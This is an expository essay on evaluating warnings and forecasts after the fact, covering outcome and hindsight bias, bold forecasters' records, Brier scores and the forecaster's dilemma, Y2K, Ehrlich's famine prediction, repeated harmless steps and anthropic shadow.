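Someone who knows exactly how likely a harm was can still show outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students read about medical decisions and gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, along with the results. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so they could not learn from the result about anything the decision maker had overlooked. They still gave higher ratings when the result was good.

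In one gamble, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated the choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Both groups knew the odds, so hindsight bias about the probability cannot easily explain the difference. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) found outcome bias again when it repeated the first of the five original studies with 692 participants instead of 20.

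The earlier dam example shows how outcome bias can affect our judgment of people who receive warnings. About 8% of the dams with a warning failed. If repairing a dam costs a tenth of what its failure would cost, and only money matters, officials do better on average by not repairing it. If 108 officials do this, nine of their dams will fail. Those nine officials made the same decision on the same evidence as the other 99, but a book about ignored warnings would include only the nine.

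### The same precaution before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how people judge the same precaution before and after the harm it was meant to prevent. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched slides and listened to a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The question was whether the city should employ an operator in winter, when no boats used the river, to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the water and cause a flood.

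The case included a warning from a civil engineer on the city's disaster commission, whose memorandum described the danger and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The commission's chairman attacked the engineer as overzealous. Other witnesses testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never the height of the new bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worth taking if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

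One group heard the evidence presented as a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard it presented as a trial, held after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only the information available when the city made its decision. Some also received instructions, meant to counteract hindsight bias, to think of all the ways events could have turned out differently.

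| Group | Decision | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | The city should hire an operator | 24% (6 of 25) |
| After the flood | The city was liable for not hiring one | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| After the flood, with instructions against hindsight | The city was liable for not hiring one | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

Three quarters of the first group would have made the same choice as the city, but more than half of the people who knew about the flood called that choice negligent. The gap of about 33 points is wider than Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's estimates suggest, and the 10% threshold may help explain why. Kamin and Rachlinski's averages imply that the estimated chance of a flood rose only from about 9% to about 13%, but that was enough to move many people's estimates above the threshold.

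The experiment is limited because a trial invites people to assign blame, unlike a planning meeting, and because participants decided individually, without the discussion a jury would have. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that people may underestimate harms that have not happened yet. If so, the group that judged before the flood was the less accurate one. The gap between the groups therefore does not show which was right about the engineer's warning.

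Hastie and colleagues found a similar gap in a 1999 study, according to The Jury Expert, a publication on trials. Participants considered a railway company that wanted to operate despite a ban. Among those who judged the case before any accident, 33% said the company should not be allowed to run its trains. Among those who learned that a train had crashed and spilled toxic chemicals, 67% called the company negligent.

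### After a false alarm

The same biases make a warning look worse when the harm does not come. Fischhoff's students had to make their probabilities add up to 100%, so when they raised the probability of the ending they had read, they had to lower the others. A warning usually concerns only two outcomes, that the harm comes or that it does not. If learning that nothing happened makes that outcome seem more probable, the warning must seem less well founded. The people who misremembered their predictions about Nixon's trips also recalled giving events that never took place a lower chance than they actually had.

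Kamin and Rachlinski didn't tell any group that the winter had been quiet, but they describe a study of police searches that made a similar comparison. Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989) asked students and adults on jury duty to assess a lawsuit against officers accused of searching illegally. The legality of a search depends on what the officers knew beforehand, but participants sided with the person suing more often when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence.

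A reasonable warning about a rare harm will usually look like a false alarm afterward. If the 13% estimate for Challenger was about right, the joints were likely to hold. After a safe landing, the Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay the launch would have looked timid, even though the evidence behind their warning would have been the same. Hindsight makes vindicated warnings look obvious and false alarms look silly, so it can make lists of either more persuasive.

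### When is it rational to learn from the outcome?

One objection to this research is that people ought to change their minds when they learn what happened. Fischhoff accepts this in principle. He imagines someone who knows of four wars just like the one in the passage, two of which the Gurkhas won, and so gives them a 50% chance. After another Gurkha victory, that person should raise the estimate, and a simple count would make it three in five, or 60%. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, similarly criticises courts for not systematically considering that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was beforehand, or of how well somebody decided.

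The Duluth flood shows how much an outcome can reasonably change an estimate of risk. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, which gives an overall estimate of 10%. A flood is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%, so by Bayes' rule a flood in the first winter should raise their confidence in the 15% figure from 50% to 75%, and their overall estimate to 12.5%. A winter without a flood should lower the estimate only to about 9.7%, because a quiet winter is likely either way. One false alarm about a rare harm is therefore weak evidence against the warning, and a flood is stronger evidence in its favour, although neither comes close to proving what the risk was.

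The 2.5-point rise in this example is smaller than the nearly four-point rise that Kamin and Rachlinski's figures imply. Part of their participants' shift may have been sensible updating, but it didn't belong in the judgment they were asked to make. A city deciding whether to hire an operator for the next winter should use everything it has learned from the flood, but a court deciding whether the city was negligent has to ask what the evidence supported beforehand. Roese and Vohs likewise consider knowledge of an outcome useful for present and future decisions, but a source of error when people use it to judge someone who could not have had it.

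The objection has more force against Fischhoff's first experiment than against his second. In the first, students could reasonably learn something about colonial wars from the ending, which they had no reason to think was false. In the second, he asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, so learning from it could not justify letting it affect their answers. Baron and Hershey's design rules out learning in another way, because their students already had all the decision maker's information. In real cases, people rarely know everything an official knew, so a bad result can be a fair reason to check for carelessness, just as a correct warning is some evidence of the warner's skill. But a bad result doesn't establish carelessness without that check.

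### Which remedies work?

Trying to avoid hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier experiments in which researchers urged people to try harder, made the task more relevant to them or rewarded unbiased answers, but the bias persisted. In a 1977 experiment described in *I knew it all along*, Fischhoff told participants about hindsight bias and instructed them to avoid it, but they still showed it.

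The most promising way to reduce hindsight bias is to argue for an outcome that did not occur. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave physicians a patient's symptoms, several possible diagnoses and the correct one. They asked some of the physicians to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. According to Roese and Vohs, this reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A reader of Wohlstetter's history could do the same by writing down why the evidence might have pointed to an attack somewhere other than Hawaii. For a false alarm, the reader would explain how the harm could have happened.

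Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their own instructions failed because participants only had to think about other outcomes, whereas the successful studies made people state reasons or list facts. Asking for too many reasons can also backfire. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people showed less bias when they had to find two explanations for how things could have turned out differently than when they had to find ten. Ten were hard to think of, and people took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for two or three.

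Imagining a different past can also strengthen hindsight bias if it supplies a neat cause for what happened. "If she had trained harder, she would have won" explains the defeat and makes it seem more predictable. "If only they had listened to the engineer" may have the same effect on readers of books about ignored warnings.

Roese and Vohs say that arguing for the opposite outcome consistently reduces hindsight bias. But in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies. That result combines different methods, so it could obscure one that works among several that don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who later included more studies of expertise and defined it more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

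Writing down a probability before the outcome lets people check their memory later, but it may not change how expected the outcome feels. In a post on preregistration (recording a study's questions and analysis before seeing the results), Rubin describes a survey of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. How expected they said their results were was unrelated to whether they had preregistered the study.

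Researchers can avoid the problem entirely by using coders who do not know how each case ended. Courts find it harder to hide the outcome from jurors. The legal scholars Wexler and Schopp proposed splitting trials so that jurors would decide on negligence before hearing about the harm, but they admitted that the jurors would probably guess there had been an accident.

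## Does one correct warning show good judgment?

Journalists and officials often ask people who correctly warned of one disaster about the next. The management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct prediction against the consensus can be a sign of poor judgment. Relying on these people is reasonable if such predictions are a sign of skill.

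### How overreaction produces correct calls

Denrell and Fang begin with a formal model of forecasting in which extreme events are rare, so a weak sign of one is usually misleading. According to NYU Stern's summary of the research, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who consider all the available information therefore seldom predict such events, while people who overreact to signals predict them more often. When an extreme event happens, the overreactors make up a large share of those who predicted it.

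Suppose, using invented numbers, that inflation jumps in five of every 100 periods. A weak sign of a jump appears before three of those five periods, but also before 19 of the 95 ordinary ones. A jump therefore follows only three of the 22 signs, or 14%. A careful forecaster who knows this never predicts a jump and makes five mistakes in 100 periods. An overreactor predicts a jump after every sign and is right three times, but makes 21 mistakes, of which 19 are false alarms and two are missed jumps. The overreactor is the worse forecaster but makes all the correct predictions of a jump.

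The result is less stark if some forecasters have better evidence. Suppose a panel has ten overreactors and one expert, whose own evidence points to a jump before 80% of jumps and before only 1% of ordinary periods. If the periods are independent, a reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that a particular forecaster is the expert.

| What the reader knows about the forecaster | Chance that this is the expert |
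|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| One correct call | 12% |
| Two correct calls | 15% |
| One correct call, and no false alarm in ten ordinary periods | 53% |

Correct calls barely help distinguish the expert from overreactors, because the expert catches 80% of jumps and overreactors catch 60%. Ordinary periods help much more, because overreactors raise 20 times as many false alarms as the expert. Denrell (2013) said in a Harvard Business Review interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. This seems plausible, because the second correct call adds so little evidence.

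One success can be evidence for or against skill, depending on who else is making forecasts. It is evidence against skill in the group of careful forecasters and overreactors, but weak evidence of skill on the panel with an expert. Researchers who model luck in other fields also disagree about this. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model of intense competition in which the biggest winners are likely to have taken excessive risks, but expected merit levels off near the top instead of falling.

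### The economists' forecasts

Denrell and Fang checked their argument against two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts. The introduction to Denrell's interview says that the laboratory participants whom people remembered for wild but successful bets were, on average, the worst predictors.

The professional forecasts came from a Wall Street Journal survey that asks roughly 50 economists to predict inflation, unemployment and other figures. In the Boston Globe article *That guy who called the big one?*, Keohane (2011) explains that Denrell and Fang used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% higher or lower than the panel's average prediction. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst record. His forecasts missed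 the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists. The most accurate forecasters were closest to conventional wisdom.

One economist on the panel, Sung Won Sohn, visited a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005, while others expected inflation to fall. He was right and ranked first in the survey that year. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

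The field data are limited, however. They cover only three years, in which the United States had no recession, and a forecaster who habitually predicts trouble would probably rank higher in a sample that included a crisis. The threshold for an extreme outcome is also low. If the panel expected inflation of 2%, a rate of 2.4% would count as extreme, although it would not be a disaster. And an average error gives every forecast the same weight, whereas someone who relies on warnings may accept many small errors to avoid missing one catastrophe. The data support the claim that bold forecasters have more correct bold calls and larger errors, but applying that claim to engineers or intelligence officers is reasoning by analogy.

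Forecasters may also make bold forecasts to get noticed, rather than because they overreact. Denrell said he chose this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic, unlike television pundits, who gain viewers by making outrageous predictions. But Mitchell and Pearce, in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, used the same newspaper's panel to investigate whether professional forecasters have incentives to be more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. A forecaster who exaggerates to get noticed may have good private judgment, but readers still get a forecast that is too extreme.

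### Calibration and the Brier score

Judging a forecaster fairly requires scoring the whole record. One measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

The Brier score measures the error of each probability forecast. For a forecast p of some event, the score is:

(p − o)²

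Here o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts, and it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Suppose disasters strike in five of 100 periods. One forecaster always gives a 90% chance of disaster, and another always gives 5%.

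| Forecast | Score in the 5 disaster periods | Score in the 95 quiet periods | Score over all 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Always 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |

The forecaster who always says 90% looks almost perfect to anyone who checks only the disasters, but does far worse over the full record. The other forecaster is perfectly calibrated but not very useful, because people can't use a forecast that never changes to decide when to take precautions.

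Checking only quiet periods is just as misleading. Someone who always gave disaster a 0% chance would score a perfect 0 in those periods and beat the calibrated forecaster. With disasters this rare, there is about a 60% chance that ten periods in a row will contain none, so a complacent forecaster can easily get the better score over a short record.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma*, a 2015 paper by the statisticians Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, explains that if people evaluate forecasts only after extreme events, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" and a skilful forecaster is bound to look bad. One of its examples is the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning, and the scientists were not finally acquitted until 2015.

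Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that forecasters could know in advance and a larger part due to chance. The "perfect" forecaster announced the knowable part. The "extremist" also knew this part but always added 2.5 to it, a large exaggeration given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. A third forecaster didn't know this part and always announced the long-run average, 0.

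| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The perfect forecaster loses on the highest outcomes because an extreme outcome usually needs a large contribution from chance, which nobody could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, the knowable part averages 0.67. On average, the perfect forecast is then 1.33 too low, while the extremist's forecast of 3.17 is 1.17 too high. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of weather forecasts, also shows mathematically that selecting the observed extremes can make even an ideal forecast look systematically too low.

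The same thing happens with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model that allowed the economy's behaviour to change over time was the most accurate overall. When they scored only the most extreme tenth of quarters, that model appeared to perform poorly and a simpler one came first.

Paying more attention to disasters creates a milder version of the problem. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) treats the extra attention that forecasts got after the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic as equivalent to giving those outcomes more weight in the score. Suppose an audience gives a forecast ten times as much weight when a disaster follows. A forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 5% then gets the best expected score by announcing (10 × 0.05) ÷ (10 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 34%.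 If the audience ignores quiet periods entirely, the forecaster does best by announcing 100%.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For warnings, this means calculating the share of warnings that came true (the predictive value) instead of the share of events that were warned about (the hit rate). They also describe scoring rules that emphasise extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. Under these rules, the perfect forecaster beat the extremist again.

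Specialists still make the mistake. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) names two recent studies that evaluated forecasts only when an extreme event occurred. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a collection of test cases for weather models, reduces the problem by adding marginal events to its heat waves, freezes and severe storms, which makes overforecasting easier to detect.

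### The forecasters of 2008

In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust, surging oil prices and a severe recession. Many people dismissed him as a crank. After the crisis he advised heads of state and became known as Dr. Doom. Keohane compares three of Roubini's later predictions with what happened.

| Date | Roubini's prediction | Outcome |
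|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Hundreds of hedge funds were about to fail, and the government would have to close the markets for a week or two | The markets stayed open |
| January 2009 | Oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year | It ended the year just under $80 |
| March 2009 | The S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year | It closed above 1,115 |

Keohane suggests that Roubini's foresight may be no better than the average person's. But Keohane chose these three predictions after learning the outcomes, so they show that being right about the crisis did not make Roubini reliable about what came next, but not how often he was wrong. Denrell and Fang's data end before the crisis, so they cannot settle how good a forecaster he was. Keohane also reports the predictions without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration.

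Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, used stricter criteria in a 2009 paper on who had foreseen the crisis. He counted only people who explained their reasoning, linked a property slump to a recession, made the prediction publicly and gave some idea of the timing. About a dozen people qualified, including Roubini. These criteria exclude vague pessimists and anyone who claimed afterwards to have known all along. But Bezemer, like Clarke and Eddy, started from a disaster that had happened, so his criteria still need testing on predictions of recessions that never came.

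The bank analyst Meredith Whitney, the Cassandra in Clarke and Eddy's chapter on 2008, is famous for both a correct warning and a wrong one. In October 2007 she argued that Citigroup was short of capital and would have to cut its dividend, which it did the following January. In December 2010 she said on *60 Minutes* that there could be 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American local governments, or more, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that this would be something to worry about within 12 months. No wave of defaults on that scale followed. Lerch and colleagues include a 2011 New York Times headline about her, "A seer on banks raises a furor on bonds", among their examples of the public's focus on extreme events.

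Two forecasts are too few to measure Whitney's skill, and they were about different things. Her Citigroup forecast concerned one consequence of one bank's shortage of capital, while her second forecast concerned many governments, each with its own finances and politics. Her success with Citigroup was therefore some evidence that she understood banks, but much weaker evidence that she understood local government debt.

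### When a correct warning counts for more

Denrell and Fang's argument and the forecaster's dilemma both depend on signals being weak. When Lerch and colleagues made the knowable part of their simulated outcomes large enough, the perfect forecaster beat the extremist even on the extreme outcomes. Strong evidence leads careful people to make extreme forecasts too, so correct extreme forecasts no longer come mainly from people who overreact. Denrell similarly distinguishes sprinting, where a lucky outsider will not win an Olympic final, from trading, where results vary so much that unskilled people sometimes get rich.

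Some people who give warnings are closer to the sprinter. Harry Markopolos gave the SEC calculations about Madoff's returns, and Roger Boisjoly had seen the blackened grease in the shuttle's joints. Other experts could examine this evidence without knowing how often either man had been right before. A habitual pessimist who offers no specific evidence is asking people to trust his track record, so the full record matters much more. Stating a mechanism helps because others can test it, but it does not make a warning true. Whitney also gave a mechanism for the local defaults she predicted, arguing that states in financial trouble would cut their support for towns and cities.

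Clarke observes that Cassandras have typically never predicted a disaster before, a test that may help to exclude habitual pessimists. In the inflation example, a quiet record was the best evidence of expertise, but only because the forecaster was watching for a jump in each of the ten periods and would have warned of one. Someone who has never published a forecast has no record to judge, unlike an engineer who has inspected 50 bridges and raised the alarm about one.

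Some forecasters have lasting skill. *Book Review* (2016), an essay on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, says that experts in his first large study were about as accurate as chance overall, but that a small group did a little better. Tetlock could identify that group because he had collected many experts' predictions, including predictions that failed.

A poorly calibrated warner can still be useful. Suppose an overconfident inspector gives a 90% chance of disaster in ten of the 100 periods, and disaster strikes in four of them. In the other 90 periods, the inspector gives a 1% chance, and disaster strikes once. The inspector's Brier score is 0.059, slightly worse than the 0.0475 of the person who always says 5%. But 40% of the inspector's warnings come true, eight times the base rate. A listener who treats each "90%" as 40% gets a score of 0.034, better than either forecaster.

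The inspector's warnings can also change which precautions are worth taking. On the base rate alone, a fully effective precaution is worth its cost only if the loss it would prevent is more than 20 times that cost. After one of the inspector's warnings, the loss only has to be more than 2.5 times the cost. A listener who dismissed the inspector for being wrong six times out of ten would ignore correct warnings about four of the five disasters.

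## When has a warning proved false?

To calculate a predictive value or a Brier score, somebody has to decide how each warning turned out. That was easy for the invented dams, but real outcomes are harder to classify. Nobody would survive to confirm a warning of human extinction. With other warnings, people may have prevented the harm, the warner may have given it only a small chance, or later generations may not see it as a harm.

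### Y2K

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits to save memory, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the 1990s, experts warned that computers worldwide might fail at the same moment. The OECD (1998), an organisation of mostly rich countries, called the amount of remaining repair work "daunting". Estimates of worldwide repair spending range from $300 billion to $500 billion. When the date came, there were hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the effort had been justified.

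Engineers found real Y2K faults. Martyn Thomas reports in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles had a fault that would have stopped them from firing. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, they shut the reactor down. Some faults were not fixed in time. A program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's dates of birth from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results that hid a high risk of Down's syndrome.

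Martyn Thomas ran Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte, so he had a stake in the repairs. A list of striking faults also leaves out the equipment that passed, but one of his cases includes a full count. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 of them used dates. Three had a fault, which is about 4% of those 83 and only 0.4% of the total, but Kraft would have had to stop the affected process if any one of them had failed.

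In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He had expressed doubts in newspaper articles in 1999, so hindsight does not explain his view. His main evidence comes from countries and organisations that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. That November a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Those countries had no serious trouble, and small firms and schools that had not prepared had few problems or none. Quiggin concludes that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed other faults as they appeared, a policy known as "fix on failure".

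The Senate committee found the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". One explanation is that Italy did more than its critics thought. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), in figures that Martyn Thomas quotes, estimated 1999 spending at about $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how much a country depends on computers, but the figures suggest that Italy made about half the American effort. Comparing the two countries therefore cannot show what would have happened without repairs.

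Late starters also benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that software companies issued their patches worldwide, which protected users who had done nothing. According to Martyn Thomas, automated tools cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. Quiggin replies that Australia should then have waited too. That would have been good advice for a single country, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the first tools. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that small organisations had simpler problems and could, for instance, write invoices by hand while they fixed the software.

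Some failures probably went unreported, though a national blackout would be much harder to hide than a billing error. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, even though reliable news services had described incidents in many of them.

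The experts had given several warnings about Y2K, with different outcomes. Some concerned chips embedded in lifts, pipelines and factory equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. This warning was wrong, and the testers knew it before the new year. Taskforce 2000's advice to avoid Italy and Germany was almost certainly a false alarm too. It came less than eight weeks before the new year, and repairs made in so short a time are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the forecast and the outcome.

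The warning that large organisations would suffer costly failures without any Y2K repairs was heeded, and its truth remains disputed. Tests found enough faults to make it credible, but nobody knows how much it would have cost to fix them after they appeared. Quiggin complains that neither Australia nor the United States later compared the costs of the repairs with their benefits. Australia's official account of its A$12 billion effort was 17 pages long.

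Quiggin also thinks officials could have known by mid-1999 that the danger was small. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, which implies nearly twice as many in 2000. No critical system had failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. This goes a little too far, because if failures are independent, a year with three expected failures will still have none about 5% of the time. The lack of critical failures in 1999 was strong evidence against hundreds of them in 2000, but much weaker evidence against five or six.

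Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that everyone claimed victory after 1 January 2000 passed quietly. He explains that few officials had argued for waiting because they would have been blamed for any failure, while those who overspent could say that the repairs had worked. Anyone can say this after a quiet outcome, so the fact that repairs were made does not show that a warning was true. Showing that requires independent evidence, such as a test of an unrepaired system.

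### Dated warnings

Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast is much easier to classify. In the prologue to *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and elsewhere did kill people in that decade, but the deaths were in the millions and the world death rate fell.

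Farmers in Asia were by then growing new, higher-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. Even if these crops prevented a mass famine, Ehrlich's warning was still wrong, because he had said that no programme could prevent one. If he had warned of mass famine unless harvests rose quickly, his warning might have counted as heeded.

The book also contains several scenarios that Ehrlich presented as possibilities. Counting each of those as a failed forecast would be unfair, but he made no such qualification in the prologue. A food crisis in some later century would not vindicate him either, because he had said when the famines would come. His failure is evidence about his judgment and reasoning, but it does not show that population growth can never cause famine.

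People do not always change their minds when a prediction fails. Quiggin writes that many people predicted computer failures for 1 January 1999 and 9 September 1999, but that when nothing happened on either day, they considered Y2K just as serious as before.

### Small chances and repeated warnings

Many people who warn of a harm give no date and say only that it might happen. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, imagines a doctor whose patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine, then ignores similar advice about 250 mg and 500 mg, again without harm. The patient then decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that the next dose might be fatal.

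Alexander calculates how much the evidence should shift opinion in a real dispute over whether Western weapons for Ukraine would provoke Vladimir Putin into using a tactical nuclear weapon. Under one theory, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of doing so, and under the other it has no chance. If someone starts with even odds between the theories, and three new types arrive without a nuclear strike, that result had a probability of 94% (0.98³) under the first theory and 100% under the second. By Bayes' rule, the first theory's probability falls only from 50% to 48.5% (0.94 ÷ 1.94).

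Three harmless steps are weak evidence against the warner's theory here because they were likely under both theories. Harmless steps are stronger evidence if the warner gave a higher chance of harm or if there are many more of them. The table shows how much confidence in the warner's theory should remain, starting from even odds each time.

| Chance of disaster per step, according to the worried theory | After 3 harmless steps | After 10 | After 100 |
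|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% | 12% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

People can therefore test a warner who gives a 2% chance of disaster at each step. Over 100 independent steps, that figure implies an 87% chance of at least one disaster, so 100 harmless steps should make listeners doubt it. But mocking the warner after only three harmless steps makes little sense. Unlikely events can also happen, as the nuclear chain reaction did after the physicist Enrico Fermi called it a "remote possibility" in 1939.

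Bold warnings lose credibility much faster. Alexander imagines Penny Panic, who says before every election that a Republican victory would end American democracy. Suppose she puts the chance at 90%, and a listener puts it near zero but thinks she is equally likely to be right. The listener's initial estimate should be about 45%. After three Republican terms in which democracy survives, it should drop to about 0.09%.

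### When each step is riskier than the last

Alexander also distinguishes Penny's warning from the doctor's by whether the danger grows. A drug becomes more dangerous as the dose rises, and even water is toxic at some dose, but he sees no reason for the danger Penny describes to increase with each election. He says he forgot this difference in 2024, when he dismissed concerns about President Biden's mental decline because similar concerns in 2020 and 2022 had seemed mistaken. He estimates that a man of Biden's age has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, so the two years since he last considered the question had added about 8%.

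The doctor and the patient can both be partly right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a drug is harmless at all of ten increasing doses. Otherwise, the lowest fatal dose is equally likely to be any of the ten.

| Doses taken without harm | Chance that the drug is harmless at all ten doses | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 91% | 9.1% |

Each harmless dose raises both the probability that the patient is right about the drug and the probability that the next dose will be fatal. A safe history can therefore be good evidence against the general fear without justifying carelessness about the next step.

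The example depends on how likely people think it is that the range they are considering includes a dangerous level. Alexander applies his argument to a proposed law requiring safety tests for the largest AI models. Critics of the law said that fears about smaller models had not come true. He replies that it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, so it is reasonable to check each new level. The critics could accept his arithmetic and still dispute how soon AI will reach a dangerous level, or how bad the harm would be when it does.

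A warning becomes untestable if the warner can always move the danger to the next step. If the doctor had said only that some dose would be fatal, no number of safe doses could have counted against the claim. Alexander advises starting with an estimate of how the danger rises and judging new warnings against it. A warner can help by saying how likely the harm is at each step, or at what point a lack of harm would be a reason to reconsider. Without such details, listeners can still consider the evidence for the danger, but they cannot score the warner as right or wrong.

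### Harms that later generations accept

Some warnings appear on lists of false alarms even though the predicted change happened. The blogger algon33 argues in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025) that this is true of many familiar examples. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Coffee houses became places where people planned revolutions, and reliance on books weakened the habit of memorising long poems. Divorce became more common after governments made it easier. People today generally think books and looms were worth the losses they caused, so the original fears look foolish.

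algon33 concedes that the warners were not wholly right, because they often predicted more damage than occurred and underestimated the benefits. The post also offers no data for some of its claims, including that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

One commenter on the post listed predictions that had failed: Dungeons & Dragons did not lead to widespread satanism, and gay marriage did not lead to the legalisation of bestiality. The same commenter objected to hand-picked examples on either side, and said that sceptics only claim that people overestimate new dangers, which would have to be tested with unbiased data. Another thought the post had confused two kinds of warning, because evidence that people correctly foresaw a decline in traditional morals has little bearing on predictions of an apocalypse. This commenter added that a new law is sometimes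 a result of changing values, not their cause. The feared change may then follow the law even though the warner was wrong about the cause.

Another reader defended the post as an answer to the common impression that doomers have always been wrong. The post does counter that impression, but it has the same weakness as Clarke and Eddy's book as evidence of how often such warnings come true.

A weaver who said that machines would take his job and make the country worse off was making a prediction and a value judgment, and was right about his job. Cloth later became cheaper, but the gains to buyers don't make his warning about weavers a false alarm. Later generations also find it hard to judge a change impartially because they grew up with it. Few people who never learned an epic poem miss reciting one. A fair classification records whether the predicted event happened, then notes separately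 who was harmed and whether people at the time or later thought the benefits were worth it.

### Warnings of human extinction

Every extinction warning whose time has run out has failed to come true, as far as anyone alive can tell. This would be so however dangerous the world was, because a correct warning would have left nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the same problem distorts estimates of natural catastrophes. In steps, their argument is:

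1. A catastrophe that wipes out intelligent life leaves nobody to observe it.
2. People who study the past must therefore live on a planet where no such catastrophe has prevented them from existing.
3. Such planets will, on average, have had fewer potentially deadly events than planets in general.
4. Scientists estimate some risks by counting past events on their own planet.
5. Those estimates are therefore too low, and the error is greater for deadlier events.

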